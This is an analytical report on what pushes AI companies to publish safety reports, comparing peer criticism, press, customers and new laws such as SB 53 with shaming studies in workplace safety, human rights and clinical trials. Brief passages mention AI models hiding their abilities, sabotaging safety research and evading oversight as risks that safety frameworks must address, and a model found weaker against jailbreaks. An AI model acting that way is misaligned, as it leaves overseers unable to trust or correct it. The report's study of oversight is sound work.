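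A gap in the rules does not prove that anyone has used it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of its models, and it has twice published unwelcome conclusions about the company's risk reports. This is decent evidence against the charge that friendship has made METR useless. It doesn't answer Gyges's objection about authority, because METR can describe a problem but has no power to make Anthropic fix it. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is also hard to dismiss, since an evaluator that expects to need another invitation has a reason to choose its words carefully. Evaluators can also lose the insiders they depend on. In October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact there.

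### What prompted these steps

Little of this happened because researchers criticised a competitor. Google named a government tester after journalists and lawmakers asked questions. OpenAI and Anthropic started testing each other's models in June 2025, before Marks and Barak wrote about Grok, and there is no sign that earlier criticism between the two companies led to it.

The September promises are a closer case. Amodei's came four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Because Coxon had just left a competitor of OpenAI, his accusation against OpenAI resembled peer criticism. But Anthropic, his former employer, responded first, and Ough thinks Amodei also had in mind the growing demand for action in Washington.

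One lab did influence another, though by example. Altman promised embedded evaluators because Amodei had just done so. Amodei has long called this a "race to the top". In a reply that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, he wrote that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible. OpenAI's promise is good evidence for his view, but the outcome is weaker evidence, because OpenAI presented the four assessors it announced in November as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said in September.

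## Peer criticism compared with press, customers and law as causes of disclosure

AI companies rarely explain why they published a safety report. Rivals, journalists, customers and regulators may all have been asking for it before it appeared, so it is hard to tell whose pressure mattered. Researchers in other fields have had similar trouble working out whether public criticism changes behaviour, but a few have found ways to test it, and their results give a rough idea of when shaming works.

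### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects them, began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about serious offenders, normally only those fined at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the cut-off. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, treated publicity near the cut-off as nearly random and compared what happened after fines just above and just below it.

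After an OSHA press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but was still present 50 kilometres away, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In a draft of the same paper, Johnson (2017) estimated 40 or more, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general finding.

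These results are about the neighbours of the company that OSHA named. A comparable study of AI would measure whether Meta or Mistral published more after seeing xAI criticised, and there seems to be no such study.

Employers improved only where unions were strong. Johnson thinks these employers feared that workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers could react too, as when Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

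### Governments accused of human rights abuses

Shaming has a weaker record against governments. Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted critical reports by Amnesty International, articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights, then examined how each government behaved the following year.

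Governments often gave their citizens more political rights after such criticism, for example by holding elections or passing laws. They rarely reduced murder, torture and other political terror, and some increased it. The improvement in political rights is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant in the study's basic analysis and appeared only in some of the alternative ones. Democracies and governments that had ratified the relevant human rights treaties did no better than others after criticism.

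Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons for the difference. A government can pass a law more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some governments also use terror to cancel out the reforms they have made under pressure.

The comparison between companies and dictatorships is limited, but it suggests what critics of AI companies can look for. A model card, like a law on paper, is fairly easy to produce, while better safeguards and real outside testing take more money and time, so documents are likely to improve before practices do. The result on treaties is also a reason not to assume that shaming will work on a company just because it has signed a promise.

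### Clinical trials with missing results

Medical research is a much closer parallel to AI, because medical researchers are also supposed to publish reports and often don't. European rules require the sponsor of a drug trial to post a summary of the results on a public registry within 12 months of the trial's end. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 British universities that had fallen behind on posting results.

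In January 2019 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies, asking them to post their missing trial results by the summer. The letter announced a public hearing at which the worst offenders would have to explain themselves. The average share of due trials for which the 20 universities had posted results rose from 29 percent in October 2018 to 91 percent in June 2021. Those averages weight every university equally, however many trials it had. Counted by trial, the universities had posted results for 119 of 232 (51 percent) at the first date and 737 of 796 (93 percent) at the second.

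The study had no control group, and campaigners were pressing the universities at the same time, but two comparisons suggest that the letters mattered. A separate assessment of 26 major European research institutions found an average reporting rate of only 28 percent. The British universities also did little beyond what the politicians asked, posting results for only about 10 percent of their trials on the American registry, which the letters did not mention. Their written policies on reporting improved less than their actual reporting, rising from 2.8 to 4.6 points out of 7.

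Campaigners had already named the universities in public. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes how they used a website, the EU Trials Tracker, to get politicians interested. The paper also describes a 2014 randomised experiment in which researchers emailed reminders about unreported trials. Six months later, results were available for 24 percent of those trials, compared with 14 percent in the control group. So some reports are missing because of neglect, and a private reminder is enough to produce them.

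The American experience shows that a law can achieve little without enforcement. *The TrialsTracker*, which introduced an earlier website of this kind in 2016, put compliance with a 2007 law on reporting trial results at one in five. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine offenders $10,000 a day but at that point had never done so. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about results that seemed to be missing. Results seemed to be missing for 29.6 percent of the trials it had checked, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results*. The FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021.

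### Whether xAI and Google were easy to shame

In the cases where shaming worked, critics could point to a clear rule and a visible breach, and someone the offender cared about was paying attention. These conditions only partly held for AI companies.

| Condition | xAI, July 2025 | Google, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | Weak, because xAI had promised transparency in general but not a report on each model | Stronger, because Google had promised reports on significant new models, though without a deadline |
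| Visible breach | Yes, since there was no report | Yes, though Google said one was coming |
| An audience the company cares about | Uncertain | Probably |

The influence of customers is the hardest of the three to judge. xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense that month without a system card, so at least one large customer did not insist on one. Google sells to governments and big companies worldwide and had published safety reports for years, which suggests that it cared what their readers thought.

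*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that AI companies respond to public assessments particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This may give criticism from a rival's researchers an advantage over a newspaper article. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so they have some of the bargaining power that unions gave the workers in Johnson's study, and Marks and Barak were writing for people whom xAI might want to hire. However, there is no evidence that xAI lost recruits over Grok 4 or worried about losing them.

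Google's case also shows why the British universities responded so well to the Commons committee's letter. In August 2025, 60 lawmakers made similar requests in a letter to Google DeepMind, but they could not cite a legal rule or summon Google to a hearing. In its published reply, Google agreed to none of the requests.

### Why xAI published a card in August 2025

xAI dated both the Grok 4 card and its first finished safety framework 20 August 2025. Marks and Barak had criticised the company about five weeks earlier, but it had several other reasons to publish.

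One pressure on xAI was European law. The EU's AI Act imposed new duties on makers of general-purpose models from 2 August, and companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign the code's safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirms that xAI signed only that chapter, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code and Meta refused. In the card, xAI describes the versions it tested as "now available to our customers, including in the EU". American critics had not asked about Europe, so xAI probably had regulators or European customers in mind.

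The law better explains why xAI published its framework than why it published the Grok 4 model card. Under the code, a company gives its framework and its reports on individual models to the European Commission's AI Office, but it only has to publish summaries, and only as far as they help to assess or reduce severe risks. The Act also gives companies two more years to comply for models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025. If Europeans could already use Grok 4 in July, xAI did not need to report on it until August 2027. In any case, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

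xAI also had an overdue promise to keep. It had agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but the draft it produced that month consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. xAI then missed its own deadline for a better version in May. It must therefore have had work on the framework to finish before anyone complained about Grok 4. This does not explain why it finished in August, or why it added a card.

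Business customers may also have given xAI a reason to publish its card for Grok 4. Microsoft offers the model on Azure, its cloud service, on a page last updated in September 2025 that refers customers to the card for details of the model's tests and safety systems. xAI also ran most of its tests on the version for developers, which matters most to business customers. However, Microsoft does not mention asking xAI for a card or say when it tested the model itself.

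Microsoft tested Grok 4 and found it "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold in the same way. It was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft advised customers to add its content filters and run their own tests before using the model. The test results were more useful to buyers than xAI's claim that Grok 4 refused almost every harmful request, because they compared the model with its competitors. A company that sells many developers' models can easily make such comparisons, and it has some reason to be frank because customers may blame it for a bad experience.

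Criticism from rivals is hard to separate from the press coverage that spread it. If the critics prompted xAI's model card for Grok 4, it should address their complaints. It addresses the main one by reporting tests for dangerous capabilities. It also reports a test of political bias, which had been in the news because Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions. xAI asked the model pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and had another model judge whether the tone of the answers differed. Grok 4 scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. xAI said it ran the test because bias in a model used on X could affect public debate. Yet the card does not discuss the searches for Musk's opinions or the companion characters that worried Barak.

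| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content | Fit with what xAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism from rivals, and press coverage of it | Soon after mid-July | Answers to the critics' complaints | Fair on timing; the card covers testing but not companions |
| European law | Around 2 August | A framework, and a report for regulators | Good for the framework, weaker for a public card on an existing model |
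| The Seoul promise | February 2025, or as soon as possible afterwards | A framework | Explains why the work had begun, but not the card |
| Business customers | Before a large customer offers the model | Tests of the developer version | Good, but nothing shows that a customer asked |

The card's tests follow the framework's risk categories, so xAI probably prepared the two documents together. Most likely, xAI was already working on the overdue framework, and the European deadline and the prospect of business customers gave it a reason to finish. The critics may have persuaded xAI to report on a model that had been out for six weeks instead of starting with the next one. That would matter, but less than persuading a reluctant company to adopt model cards.

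The model cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast came out at about the same time as the models, although reporters quoted no rival researcher demanding them. Lasting pressures such as law and customers explain their publication better than a few posts in July do. Reusing the tests and format it had just created would also have taken xAI little work.

Google published its dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, almost three months before the European duties began, so the law did not require it to. Pressure from journalists and policy experts is a better explanation, unless Google had always planned to publish then. Regulation may have contributed to its fuller report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, because by then Google had signed the European code and California had passed its own law.

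### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outsiders took part in it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also forbids misleading statements about these risks and about whether the developer is following its framework.

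New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies much less time to report accidents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Give to the AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
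| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalties are by far the largest, but much of what companies must write under the code goes to officials. California's law is the most useful to the public because, unlike the White House and Seoul promises, it sets a deadline for the report on each new model. Its main weakness is verification. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that SB 53 does not directly require third-party evaluation, so a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. The paper argues that companies still have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use the published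 framework against them.

A legal deadline has not ended late reports. xAI published its report on Grok 4.20 seven weeks after the public beta began in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Whether this was lawful may depend on the beta's purpose, since the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Any dispute would now be about the meaning of a statute, whereas Google was interpreting a voluntary promise when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and no court could overrule its reading.

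### How xAI rewrote its framework

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and states near the top that it complies with the law. This is much stronger evidence of a legal cause than the single mention of the EU in the Grok 4 card.

xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk and said that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It also said it would review the risk of a model evading oversight before using the model widely inside the company. The document shows signs of haste. In the description of one biology benchmark, a stray footnote and page number interrupt a sentence, apparently left over from pasting in older text.

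xAI still said only that it "may publish" its results, and that it might remove details to protect the public, national security or its intellectual property. The law was now stricter on disclosure than the framework, because it requires a report with each new model.

The framework kept both numerical limits from August. When xAI exceeded the MASK limit with Grok Code Fast 1, it risked only embarrassment. From January 2026, exceeding it could have violated state law. xAI might have cited the framework's exception for releases with large benefits, but it would have had to argue this to the attorney general. By the end of June, xAI had removed both limits.

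xAI may simply have agreed with critics that the MASK limit was a poor one. But a law that requires companies to follow their own rules also gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and left its more detailed safety policy voluntary. The legally binding document sets out levels of risk but, in Gallagher's account, commits the company to no particular safeguards at each level. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the existence of two documents is a matter of record.

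### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment in models at that level, such as protection against a model hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

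OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It based that judgement on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, because it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. It had explained its interpretation of the framework in the model's system card.

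Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reported that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed. The Midas Project added that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings of how long AI systems can work alone.

The critics have the stronger argument. OpenAI relied on an exception that readers could not find in its framework, and the exception depended on an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. But OpenAI disclosed its interpretation at launch, which makes it harder to accuse the company of deception. It could have avoided the dispute by changing the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it.

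In July 2025, Marks had compared xAI with other labs and called its conduct reckless, and xAI could ignore him. The Midas Project, by contrast, could quote a rule, compare it with OpenAI's own system card, and name an official who might impose a fine. OpenAI had to explain what its words meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

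Accusing a company of breaking the law also requires more care than calling it irresponsible. *Fortune* revised Nolan's article on the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and making clear in the headline that the company disputed the claim. The need for such care may be one reason the accusers in the article are campaigners and not researchers at rival labs. An employee who publicly accuses a competitor of breaking the law could involve their own employer in a legal dispute, and might prompt the competitor to examine that employer's reports just as closely.

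SB 53's fines would hardly matter to OpenAI. Gallagher compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with the company's $730 billion valuation. OSHA's fines were small too, and employers feared its press releases more. Under SB 53, an official finding that a company broke the law could likewise do more damage than the fine. But the state would have to investigate and announce its findings, which the FDA seldom did when trial results were missing.

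### Weaker promises and xAI's lower grade

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do.

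Gallagher describes how this happened at Anthropic, which removed its pledge in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. His point is serious, because a company that must stop work when a test gives a bad result has a strong reason to want a good one. But dropping the pledge removed the main commitment outsiders could have held Anthropic to.

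SB 53 did not prevent any of this, because it requires a company to publish its framework and follow it but allows the company to replace a strict version with a looser one. The laws therefore seem better at getting companies to describe their safety practices than at keeping those practices strict. This resembles Hafner-Burton's finding that governments improved more on paper than in their treatment of prisoners. But competition explains the AI companies' weaker pledges well enough without assuming that they deliberately offset better disclosure with weaker commitments.

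xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F overall. The reviewers complained that it had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and that nothing in its framework connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding", which is a fair description of what happened with Grok Code Fast 1.

The grade is a poor measure of xAI's disclosure, partly because the reviewers also failed the company for harm its products had done, such as the reported use of Grok to create sexual images of minors. For information sharing they gave it a D, the same as Alibaba and Z.ai and slightly better than DeepSeek and Mistral. At least one grading sheet treats Grok 4.1 as xAI's current model, although the much fuller report on Grok 4.20 had been out since April. The evidence also predates the Grok 4.5 card, in which the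 company did report a test of AI research.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. These are reasons to treat the exact ranks with caution, but they do not affect the finding about the pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

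The index is an attempt to change companies by shaming them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He noted that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little interest at first. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, and seems to care less about this audience now than it may have before.

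Under the new conditions in the pause pledges, a company may relax its own safeguards when others lack similar ones, so a rival's poor safety record could become an excuse for doing this. There is no evidence that any lab has criticised a competitor for this purpose, but a researcher who shows that a rival is careless may unintentionally help their own employer justify doing less.
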